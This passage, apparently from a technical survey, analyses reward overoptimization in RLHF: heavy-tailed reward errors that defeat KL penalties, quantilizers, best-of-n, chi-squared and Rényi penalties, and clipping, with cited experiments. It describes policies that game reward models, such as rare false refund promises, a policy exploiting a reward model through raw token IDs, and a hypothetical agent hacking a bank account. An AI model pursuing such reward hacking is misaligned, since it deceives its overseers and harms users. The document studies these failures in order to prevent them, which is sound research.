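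"Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieved no improvement in true reward, which might be tolerable. But if the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, a small KL no longer limits how far it can fall. The forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, which presented the theorem before the paper did, notes that true reward could then even go to minus infinity. An assistant whose rare mistakes can do unlimited damage would be an example.

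The construction depends on very large density ratios, which a cap on the ratio would rule out. At t = 1,000,000, P makes the extreme replies 10^13 times as likely as B does. Best-of-n would need about 1,800 draws for the same 15 points, at a KL of about 6.5 nats. Zhang and colleagues show more generally that the expected reward of best-of-n grows only as a power of log n when the tail falls like exp(−x^θ), even for θ below one, where the tail is heavy.

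With such tails, the failure can also depend on replies that B would almost never produce. If S(x) = exp(−√x), the construction with c = 10 and t = 1,000,000 gains about 10 points at a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, but B's probability of a reply above the threshold t is e^(−1,000).

### Light tails are not quite enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove a reassuring theorem for the light-tailed case. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error, both the true reward and the error are light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. Then the true reward of the KL-penalized optimum goes to infinity as λ goes to zero. The error must also be independent of the true reward, a condition that appears in their discussion but not in the theorem's statement.

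The tilt multiplies B's probability by exp(true reward/λ) × exp(error/λ). Because the true reward and the error are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of the true reward. That distribution is therefore the same as if the company had optimized the true reward directly with the same λ, and the error only adds KL.

But this argument holds only if the tilt exists, and light tails don't guarantee that. Suppose the error is exponential with rate 1 and the true reward is standard normal. The exponential distribution is light-tailed, since exp(x/2) × e^(−x) goes to zero. Tilting turns the error into an exponential with rate 1 − 1/λ, which exists only if λ > 1. The true reward becomes normal with mean 1/λ.

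| λ | True reward, exponential error | Average exponential error | True reward, normal error | Average normal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 11 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1.01 | 0.99 | 101 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | No optimum | No optimum | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | No optimum | No optimum | 10 | 10 |

With exponential error, an optimum exists only for λ above 1, and its true reward never exceeds 1. At λ = 1.01 the optimal policy is 96 nats from B, a distance that would raise the true reward to 9.8 if the error were standard normal. The theorem therefore needs a stronger assumption than light tails, namely that the average of exp(s × error) under B is finite for every s. Normal and bounded errors satisfy it.

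### Selecting the top fraction

Quantilizers and best-of-n don't use the size of the reward to set probabilities, so an infinite average of exp(r/λ) doesn't affect them. Heavy-tailed errors still affect them by changing which replies rank highest. Kwa and colleagues model this by conditioning on a proxy reward of at least t, which amounts to quantilizing.

These results again assume that the error and the true reward are independent. If the true reward has no upper limit and the error's tail falls so fast that S(t+1)/S(t) goes to zero, the average true reward among the selected replies goes to infinity as t rises. If the error is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed) and the true reward's tail is lighter by more than a factor of t, that average returns to its value under B.

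An earlier forum post by Thomas and Kwa, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explains the difference. Among normal draws that are at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are at least five above. Extreme values are so improbable that a very large sum of two normal variables usually comes from two fairly large terms. With heavy tails, a huge sum most likely comes from one huge term and one ordinary one. If the error has the heavier tail, it is almost always the huge term.

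In the proof, the probability of a true reward v among the selected replies is proportional to its probability under B times the chance that the error exceeds t − v. When the error is heavy-tailed and t is large, that chance is nearly the same for every ordinary value of v, so selection barely changes the distribution of true reward.

The next table takes a standard normal true reward and compares errors with the tail x^(−3) to normal errors with the same variance.

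| Share selected (q) | True reward, heavy-tailed error | True reward, normal error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 9.5% | 1.28 | 1.34 |
| 1.1% | 0.77 | 1.99 |
| 0.11% | 0.31 | 2.52 |
| 0.0001% | 0.03 | 3.74 |

Mild selection works about equally well with either error. When errors are heavy-tailed, a quantilizer that selects the top millionth of replies gains almost nothing, although it may make a harmful reply a million times as likely. With the exponential error from the previous table, the average levels off at 1, which is also the ceiling for the tilt.

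El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find the same three patterns for other distributions. When the true reward is uniform between 0 and 1, exponential errors make the true reward of the selected options plateau, and power-law errors eventually return it to its average before selection. When the true reward and the errors are both normal, the correlation between proxy and true reward among the selected options falls, but extremely slowly. For thick-tailed errors, they suggest a rough lower limit of √(1/ρ² − 1) on the selected fraction q, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true reward before selection. Under this limit, a correlation of 0.99 justifies selecting the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% would require 0.99995. The limit is a heuristic, and the table shows that the best q depends on the distributions.

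Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with the true reward spread twice as widely as most of the errors. With normal errors, the true reward of the selected sample kept rising with n. With lognormal or Student t errors, it peaked when n was around 100 to 1,000 in five of six cases, and around 100,000 in the other. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, selection never helped noticeably.

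Best-of-n can also fail when every tail is normal. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat it as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Let correct answers have mean score μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and incorrect ones μ_w and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, more draws help at first and then hurt. The best incorrect answer catches up at roughly

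n = exp [(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

If the means are one point apart and σ_c is 1, this is about 7 draws when σ_w is 1.5 and about 270,000 when σ_w is 1.2. Yano and colleagues found results consistent with this theory in experiments on synthetic data and on scores from real reward models. The error here depends on whether the answer is correct, so the theorems that assume independence do not apply.

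### The tails of real reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined the score distributions of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

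Because random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33, but its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used it in 1% of replies would raise the average score by 0.026 and have a KL of 13.35 nats. That is too much KL for so small a gain, so the sequences the search found can't be used to build the policies in the theorem.

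This evidence is reassuring only about the part of the distribution it covers. A reply with a one-in-a-million probability had less than a 2% chance of appearing among 16,000 samples, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences. A light-tailed proxy reward also doesn't prove that its error is light-tailed, because a heavy-tailed error and a heavy-tailed true reward could cancel, though Kwa and colleagues consider that unlikely.

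Later measurements on ordinary samples agree with theirs. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined how a more recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored partial solutions to competition mathematics problems. The overall score distributions were skewed and often had several peaks, but the top 20% of scores closely fitted a normal curve in all the cases shown. However, the top 20% is much less extreme than the one-in-a-billion replies in the construction.

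*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily such measurements give wrong results. The tail index ξ is zero for an exponential-type tail and positive for a power law (1/3 for x^(−3)). Zhou estimated ξ for the toxicity scores of 30,000 outputs from each of four language models. The estimates of about 0.9 to 1.2 suggested very heavy tails, but toxicity scores range from 0 to 1, and a bounded score cannot have heavy tails. After a transformation that removed the bounds, the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input seemed to raise ξ by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009.

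Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a standard tail model nor checked whether their estimates were stable across thresholds. The standard error of a fitted ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of scores above the threshold. The top 5% of 16,000 scores is 800, which gives a standard error of about 0.035 when ξ is near zero. That is small enough to distinguish a normal tail from one that decays as x^(−3), but only if the tail already has its final shape within the top 5%. A fit to ordinary samples cannot reveal a separate group of exploits that those samples missed.

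Zhang and colleagues found evidence of such a group in the same Skywork model. They trained a small policy to exploit it by passing the policy's token IDs to the reward model without the prompt and without converting them to text. With a KL penalty, the rewards developed a much heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The Skywork score kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the score from a different reward model rose and then fell. However, the theorem concerns the tail under B, and these rewards came from a policy trained to find extreme scores through an interface that ordinary training doesn't offer. The experiment still shows that a reward model can look well behaved on ordinary samples but give abnormally high scores to sequences that an optimizer can reach.

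Rewards from outside a language model may have heavier tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* mentions financial returns, wealth, and physics simulators in which an exploit can produce values thousands of times larger than normal. An agent rewarded for its expected wealth might do best with a policy that has a tiny chance of hacking its bank account. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm with a proxy that underestimated how strongly past recommendations change a user's preferences. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the proxy and true scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, while the best true score was 56,539.

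### Would training find these policies?

By the theorem, bad policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues stress that training need not reach them. These low-KL policies are one of many families that get a high penalized reward. With a fixed penalty, Kwa and colleagues think proxy reward and KL are more likely to grow together, in which case true reward may grow too.

Reinforcement learning also has to sample a reply before it can reinforce it. With the tail x^(−3), B writes a reply that scores above 1,000 about once in a billion attempts. A commenter on the forum post added that if such replies do appear in training, developers should easily notice their extreme rewards as outliers. The authors had written that the failure could be "impossible" to detect, and in response they changed this to "difficult". They remain concerned about future training methods that optimize better and are harder for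 people to inspect.

An optimizer can reach an extreme reward much more easily if smaller versions of the same exploit also increase the reward. Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on a reward model's score plus an artificial heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The algorithm adjusted the KL penalty during training to aim for a fixed KL divergence. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it filled its replies with the word, and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. This failure was obvious from the text, whereas the policies in the theorem behave like B almost all the time.

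Zhang and colleagues made a proxy reward heavy-tailed in another way, by raising its scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs, which left the ranking of replies unchanged. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while the proxy reward generally kept rising. Scale may explain part of this, since the eighth power turns a score of 3 into 6,561 and the weight of the penalty did not change.

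Kwa and colleagues expect true reward to end up near its level under B when a developer caps the KL at a fixed value. They imagine an AI that can adjust how good its replies are, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme those exploits are. Once the exploits are extreme enough, the AI gains more by using the allowed KL for them than for better replies.

A calculation supports them. The tail x^(−3) is cut off at a maximum reward of one million so that an optimum exists, and the true reward is standard normal and independent of the error. With a KL budget of 0.15 nats, the optimal policy gives a reply with near-maximal proxy reward about once in 240 replies, which raises its average proxy reward by about 4,000 points. Its average true reward is only 0.00004 points above B's. Optimizing true reward alone with the same budget would have raised it by 0.55 points.

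### Finite outputs and clipped rewards

A model that writes at most a fixed number of tokens has finitely many possible replies, so its reward has a maximum and can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well. The calculation with a maximum of one million shows that KL penalties can still fail when the reward is bounded.

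For a finite model, a developer can look at individual exploits instead. A reply x whose reward exceeds the ordinary level by R starts to dominate the exponential tilt when λ falls below about R/ln[1/B(x)]. For the best sequence that Kwa and colleagues found for Starling, this threshold is 2.57/1,340, or about 0.002, so the sequence would dominate only under a very weak penalty. For a reply with a reward of one million and a probability of 10^(−18), the threshold is about 24,000.

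Limiting the reward itself is more reliable. Clipping does this by replacing every score beyond a cap with the cap. If every reward lies in a range of width R, a policy's average can exceed B's by at most R × √(KL/2). With rewards between 1 and 10, a KL of 0.0003 nats allows a gain of at most 0.11 points, compared with 15 for the unlimited tail. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping would have prevented the failure in their PPO experiment, and that researchers training agents on Atari games routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

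The limit has to apply to each reply's reward. Kwa and colleagues consider an optimizer that instead applies a function with a maximum to the average reward. Because this limits how much the average can contribute, the optimizer does best by reaching a huge average at almost no KL, and all near-optimal policies have a true reward close to B's.

Clipping can also introduce errors. For example, the true reward for trading stocks is heavy-tailed, and clipping a trading agent's profits removes any incentive for it to consider very large gains and losses.

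A bounded reward rules out unlimited proxy gains but can still favour bad replies, as predicted satisfaction favours false refund promises. To prevent this, the cap has to be low enough to remove the exploit's advantage. In the example where unusually helpful replies score 8 and false promises score 10, a cap of 8 makes them tie. The tilt then keeps the two in B's proportions, 99 to 1, so false promises never exceed 1% of replies for any λ. But the cap also removes any reason to prefer a reply that deserves a 10 over one that deserves an 8.

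## Penalties that limit large density ratios

Instead of clipping the reward, a developer can change the penalty so that it penalizes large density ratios more heavily. A chi-squared penalty does this because it averages P/B, while KL averages the logarithm of P/B. Suppose a policy moves a small probability p onto replies that have a much smaller total probability b under B. This adds about p ln(p/b) to the KL, but p²/b to chi-squared. In the heavy-tailed example, where the KL was only 0.0003 nats, p is 10^(−5) and b is 10^(−18), so chi-squared is about 100 million.

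### Bounding averages and events

Let f(x) be any property of a reply that can be written as a number, and let f̄ be its average under B. Then

average of f under P − f̄ = Σ B(x) [P(x)/B(x) − 1] [f(x) − f̄]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most √(χ² × variance of f under B), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of P from B. If f is 1 for replies in some set E and 0 for all others, its variance is at most B(E), and so

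P(E) ≤ B(E) + √(χ² × B(E))

Best-of-10 has a χ² of about 4.26. If a disaster has a probability of one in a million under B, the bound is 0.000001 + √0.00000426, or about 0.2%. A policy that causes the disaster at that rate and otherwise behaves like B has almost the same χ², so the bound is nearly tight. The limits based on best-of-10's density ratio and KL were 0.001% and 13%, respectively.

If the disaster becomes a thousand times rarer under B, the chi-squared limit falls by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000. That is much better than under a KL budget, where the limit barely falls, but worse than under a density-ratio bound, where it falls by the full factor of 1,000.

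The same inequality limits how much a policy can gain from a heavy-tailed reward, provided the reward's variance is finite. A reward with the tail x^(−3) has a standard deviation of 0.87 under B, so no policy with a χ² of 4.26 can raise its average by more than 1.8 points. With the heavier tail x^(−1.5), the variance is infinite and the earlier construction works again. At a threshold of 10^12, it raises the average reward by about 30 points with a χ² of only 0.0001.

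Total variation is a worse basis for a penalty than KL because it ignores how unlikely a reply is under B. The optimizer therefore does best by moving probability from the lowest-scoring replies to the single highest-scoring one. Cohen and colleagues similarly prove that when agents act over time under a total-variation limit, only actions that maximize expected reward become more likely than under B, even if B copies trusted humans perfectly. Best-of-10 has a total variation of about 0.70 from B, and a limit at that value would allow the one-in-a-million disaster 70% of the time.

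### From correlation to true reward

These bounds treat the reward error as unknown. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) adds the correlation ρ between the proxy and true rewards under B. They regard a reward as a reasonable proxy if this correlation is positive. In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes when cars drive the way people do. But an optimizer that controls some of the cars can raise average speed by using them to block the on-ramps, which leaves the cars behind them stuck indefinitely.

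Rescale both rewards to have average 0 and standard deviation 1 under B. The combination "proxy − ρ × true" then has average 0 and variance 1 − ρ². Using it as f in the inequality above and rearranging gives

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)]

where both gains are relative to B and in standard deviations. A company can therefore raise true reward by raising the bracket above zero, without ever optimizing true reward directly.

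In the refund example, the proxy and true rewards agree on 99.9% of the imitator's replies, but their correlation is only 0.12 because the remaining 0.1% are so harmful. A 0.1-quantilizer has a χ² of 9, and the formula guarantees that it improves on the imitator by at least 0.41 points; the actual improvement is 1.82 points. For a 0.01-quantilizer, χ² is 99 and the formula no longer guarantees an improvement, and this quantilizer is in fact worse than the imitator.

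The correlation ρ is hard to estimate. A sample of 500 replies has a 61% chance of containing no false promises, in which case the estimated correlation is exactly 1 and the formula sets the penalty to zero. The bound can also be too cautious. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every ρ between 0 and 1, there are problems in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound is not positive for any policy.

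For an agent that acts repeatedly, the theorem uses the occupancy measure, which is the share of time the agent spends in each combination of situation and action, with later steps counting for less. Penalizing only differences in actions can miss large changes in the situations they lead to. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy took similar actions to the base policy, usually giving slightly less insulin, but the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, penalizing differences in actions is equivalent to penalizing differences in occupancy.

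The divergence between occupancy measures cannot be computed exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, then estimate the divergence from its output. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with each method at its best penalty weight.

| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Gridworld |
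|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no optimization | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |

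In the glucose task, penalizing occupancy instead of actions mattered, but the choice between KL and chi-squared made little difference. Chi-squared did much better than KL only in the gridworld, a toy task about watering tomatoes. Its 0.13-point lead on the chatbot task is smaller than the variation between KL runs. Choosing the best penalty weight also required the true reward, which a company would not have.

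### Weights that grow linearly

A chi-squared penalty changes the shape of the optimal policy. Suppose P maximizes expected proxy reward minus (λ/2) × χ². At the optimum, r(x) − λP(x)/B(x) has the same value t for every reply that P uses, and so

P(x) = B(x) × (r(x) − t)/λ if r(x) is above t, and 0 otherwise

with t chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. A reply's weight grows in proportion to its reward above t, where the exponential tilt's weight grows exponentially. If rewards span a range R, no reply becomes more than 1 + R/λ times as likely as under B.

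In the refund example, a λ of 0.49 gives an average predicted satisfaction of 6.99, matching the exponential tilt in the earlier comparison with best-of-10. False promises make up 1.1% of replies instead of the tilt's 3.7%, and the expected true reward is 5.93 instead of 3.27. If the reward model scored false promises at 20 instead of 10, their share would rise to 3.1%, compared with 99.7% for the tilt.

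*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses this penalty in a method called χ²-preference optimization. The method modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. DPO can infer a reply's reward from the policy because, for an exponential tilt, the reward equals λ log(P/B) plus a constant. With a pure chi-squared penalty, this inference fails for replies below t, since they all have probability zero whatever their reward. The method therefore adds a KL penalty, which keeps every probability positive. In the code, the change from DPO amounts to replacing log(P/B) with P/B + log(P/B).

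Their argument for chi-squared concerns what a reward model can learn from a limited number of comparisons between B's replies. Such a model is accurate on average under B, but P may favour replies it has hardly seen. By Cauchy–Schwarz again, the average size of the error under P is at most

√((1 + χ²) × average squared error under B)

so a penalty on χ² discourages P from going where the reward model may be wrong. With n comparisons and a suitable λ, the trained policy falls short of any chosen competitor by at most an amount proportional to √((1 + χ²)/n), where χ² is now the competitor's divergence from B. The guarantees for DPO depend instead on how poorly B covers the worst policy the model could represent. Both kinds of guarantee have constants that grow exponentially with the range of rewards, and Huang and colleagues also assume that the model can represent the optimal policy exactly.

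The paper illustrates the difference with an example of four actions. B chooses a mediocre action, worth 0.5, half the time. It chooses a good action, worth 1, and a bad one, worth 0, with probability 1/(2n) each, and otherwise takes another worthless action. With n comparisons, there is a substantial chance that neither rare action appears in the data, and the reward model may then confuse the two. If it does, with n = 1,000 and λ = 0.072, the exponential tilt takes the bad action about half the time. Under the chi-squared penalty with the same λ, the probability is at most 0.7%. A larger λ would protect the tilt too, but the tilt would then make too little use of correct rewards.

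Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on a summarization task, using a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge. With a penalty weight of 0.05 and one pass through the data, the win rates were nearly equal, at 56.5% for the new method and 55.8% for DPO. After four passes, they fell to 48.0% and 38.0%. With a weight of 0.005 and four passes, DPO's win rate fell to 0.5%, while the new method's was 51.6%. At the same weight, the new method also stayed much closer to B in KL, so part of its advantage may come from stronger regularization.

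### Rényi penalties

Zhang and colleagues study limits on Rényi divergences of any order α above 1, where order 2 corresponds to chi-squared. The optimal policy again gives zero weight to replies whose reward r(x) is below some threshold t, and it weights the others by (r(x) − t)^(1/(α−1)). At order 4, for example, a reply's weight is proportional to the cube root of r(x) − t. As α rises, the weights above the threshold become more equal, and in the limit the policy is a quantilizer.

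Their main theorem for language models assumes that, under B, the probability of a reward more than x away from the average falls at least as fast as 2 exp(−(x/C)^θ) for some C and θ. Values of θ below one allow heavy tails. Writing D for the Rényi divergence of P from B, any policy then satisfies

gain in average reward ≤ C × (2^(1/θ) × (D + k)^(1/θ) + 2)

where k depends only on α and θ. A fixed Rényi budget therefore rules out unlimited gains in proxy reward, which a fixed KL budget does not. The proof also limits losses, so if the true reward has tails of this kind, it can't fall without limit either.

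The theorem doesn't cover power laws such as x^(−3), whose tails are heavier than the assumption allows for any θ. Its bound is also loose at small budgets, since the right-hand side exceeds 2C even when P equals B and the gain is zero. At large budgets, the bound is much tighter than the variance bound from the start of this section. With θ = 1/2, it grows as the square of D, while √χ² grows exponentially with D.

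For best-of-n, averaging powers of the density nu^(n−1) gives

D ≤ log [n^α/(α(n−1) + 1)]/(α−1)

The Rényi divergence of best-of-n from the base policy is at most log n at every order, so Zhang and colleagues' theorem applies to best-of-n without any further penalty. With n = 10 and order α = 2, the divergence is log(100/19), or 1.66 nats.

To test Rényi penalties, Zhang and colleagues repeated their KL runs on proxy scores raised to high powers, this time using Rényi orders from 2 to 10. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model that they had fine-tuned on conversations. They optimized it for up to 1,500 steps against a smaller reward model trained on human preferences.

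The stronger reward model's score, which had collapsed under KL, usually rose and levelled off under the higher orders. Adding heavy-tailed random noise to the rewards, in place of the powers, produced the same contrast. The attack on the Skywork reward model described in the previous section produced it too. With orders 2 and 4, extreme rewards became less common and the second reward model's score levelled off instead of declining.

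These results fit the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of the order. Zhang and colleagues used the same penalty weight throughout, and a Rényi divergence never decreases as its order increases, so the higher orders also imposed a stronger penalty. A KL penalty with a larger weight might have prevented some of the collapse.

Chi-squared and the higher orders are hard to estimate from samples, because they protect against rare replies with enormous density ratios, which a sample tends to miss. In the heavy-tailed example with a χ² of 100 million, nearly all of that comes from one reply in 100,000. A developer who estimated χ² from 1,000 of the policy's replies would have a 99% chance of seeing no such reply.

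### Staying where the reward model has data

Distance from B is only an indirect guide to where the reward model is reliable. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead use the reward model's own training data. They train one network both to score replies and to predict the next token of the replies in that data. A token with a predicted probability of zero is "unsupported", and the method assigns it the lowest possible value during reinforcement learning. Supported tokens keep their ordinary values. A language model rarely predicts a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the cutoff has to be a small positive threshold.

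To check whether the proxy reward is less reliable on unsupported replies, Dai and colleagues collected replies written during training and paired each with one from the initial model. They used a larger reward model in place of the true reward. The proxy agreed with the larger model on 75.9% of pairs when the replies were supported and on 58.1% when they contained unsupported tokens. Random guessing would agree on 50%.

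Dai and colleagues optimized Alpaca-7B against proxy reward models of three sizes. Most of the alternatives to their method, which included a KL penalty and ensembles of reward models, showed overoptimization. With their method, the true score kept rising even at KL divergences from the initial model where runs with a KL penalty had begun to fail. They also prove that an idealized version of the method converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

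However, this restricts which replies P may use without capping density ratios. If a few false refund promises appear in the reward model's data, their tokens are supported, and the optimizer can make the promises arbitrarily common. Protection then depends on the reward model scoring them correctly, and Dai and colleagues assume a well-trained reward model.

### The imitator's own mistakes

Chi-squared and Rényi penalties limit how much the optimizer amplifies B's behaviour. They don't correct B, because they are zero whenever P equals B, even if B makes mistakes. In the earlier example, the careful staff make one false promise in a billion replies and the imitator makes one in a thousand. A χ² limit of 4.26 would keep false promises below 0.0066% of replies if measured from the staff, but allows 6.6% when measured from the imitator. The bound is about a thousand times looser because the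 imitator makes false promises a million times as often as the staff.

The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues has the same dependence, since it guarantees an improvement over B. If the imitator's true reward is two points below the staff's, a policy with a guaranteed gain of 0.41 points could still be 1.59 points below the staff's.

Total variation satisfies the triangle inequality, so a policy's distance from the staff is at most its distance from the imitator plus the imitator's distance from the staff, which is 0.001 here. But this helps little when the limit on distance from the imitator already allows a disaster 70% of the time.

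The argument about simple inhuman behaviour also applies to Rényi penalties of higher order. In the proof by Cohen and colleagues, the logarithm of the density ratio is at most Δ bits for every sequence of future actions, so the Rényi divergence of every order is also at most Δ bits. Higher orders do restrict occasional switching. In the subscription example, where the switch has a probability of about one in a million under B, a χ² limit of 4.26 allows it in about 0.2% of conversations, compared with 13% under the matching KL budget.

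The pessimistic imitator would help with these penalties as it does with KL. Its probabilities never exceed the staff's, so any policy within a given chi-squared or Rényi budget of the imitator is within the same budget of the staff.

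## Errors shared by the imitator and the reward model

The imitator and the reward model often come from the same people, pretraining and samples, so both can be wrong about the same replies. The theorems about heavy-tailed rewards do not cover this case because they assume the reward error is independent of the true reward. Under that assumption, with light enough tails, stronger optimization should keep raising true reward. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, yet an earlier experiment with ordinary reward models found that true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased.

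### The overoptimization curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the effect less expensive to measure by replacing human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. A language model trained on human demonstrations wrote 100,000 pairs of replies, and the gold model marked the better reply in each pair. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

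Gold reward rose at first and later fell. With d standing for the square root of KL(P‖B), these formulas fit the gains:

best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still held up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

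Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage, but a larger policy did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization. Both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. A KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given KL. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

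*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold reward. In these methods, the network that defines the reward is also the policy.

### Why light tails did not prevent the fall

Gao and colleagues knew that independent noise could not explain their curves. If the gold reward and the noise are independent and normal, replies whose proxy score is u above average have a gold reward that is above average by

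u × variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of noise)

If the gold reward and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed with equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real, and the gold reward never falls. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall seen in its experiments mainly to replies unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may learn to prefer length without limit.

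Kwa and colleagues also think that the error depends on the true reward, and that optimizing for high error may bring out features that people dislike. They allow for other explanations, for example that OpenAI's reward models have heavy-tailed errors and the open models they tested don't.

The dependence between the error and the true reward can be subtle. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is therefore light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. But a very high proxy score is much more likely to come from an ordinary reply with a large error than from an extraordinary reply. Selecting the top 37% of replies by proxy score gives an average true reward of 0.74, while selecting the top 5% gives 0.34. As selection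 becomes stricter still, the average eventually climbs back towards 1, because the best of the ordinary replies need the smallest errors to reach a very high score. Kwa and colleagues state incorrectly that it goes to 0. The average never grows without limit, as it would with independent errors.

### How the errors multiply

None of this involves the imitator's own mistakes. To include them, let E be some unwanted behaviour and r the proxy reward. The exponential tilt gives each reply a probability of B(x) exp(r(x)/λ)/Z. Adding this up over E and dividing by H(E) gives

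P(E)/H(E) = [B(E)/H(E)] × [average of exp(r/λ) over B's replies in E] / Z

where Z is the same average over all of B's replies. The first factor is the imitator's error on E, and the rest is the effect of the reward.

Suppose E is a habit of inventing delivery dates. The staff do it in 0.1% of replies and the imitator does it in 1%. The reward model scores these replies 2 points too high and gives all other replies the same score, 2 points lower. With λ = 0.5, optimization multiplies the odds of a reply with an invented date by e^4, or about 55.

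| Imitator's rate | Reward model | Optimized policy's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, as among staff | No error | 0.1% |
| 1% | No error | 1% |
| 0.1% | Overrates by 2 | 5% |
| 1% | Overrates by 2 | 36% |

"No error" means the reward model scores the habit the same as everything else. The imitation error alone adds about 1 percentage point and the reward error alone about 5, but together they add 35. Best-of-50 gives a similar result if the reward model ranks the habit highest. Invented dates then appear in 5% of replies when sampling from the staff and 39% when sampling from the imitator.

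An imitator error and a reward model error multiply when they affect the same behaviour, even by chance. A common cause makes that overlap more likely. Suppose there are ten bad habits, each appearing in 0.1% of the staff's replies. The imitator overproduces one of them tenfold, and the reward model overrates one by 2 points. If these are different habits, the ten habits together appear in about 7% of the optimized policy's replies. If they are the same habit, that share rises to 36%. Unrelated errors would fall on the same habit only one time in ten.

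A KL budget handles this case better than a fixed penalty weight. With a perfect imitator, the policy that invents dates 5% of the time is 0.155 nats from B. With the flawed imitator and the same λ, the policy is 0.99 nats from B and invents dates 36% of the time. Holding it to 0.155 nats would require raising λ to about 0.82 and would lower the rate to 10%, which is still a hundred times the staff's rate.

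### Why the errors coincide

People's tastes affect both the imitator and the reward model. Staff who invent delivery dates to reassure customers may also give high marks to colleagues who do the same. The habit is then already common in H, and the reward model learns to favour it too. In one dialogue task in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), both models learned from the same set of human comparisons. The reward model was trained on one half, and the starting policy imitated the preferred replies in the other half.

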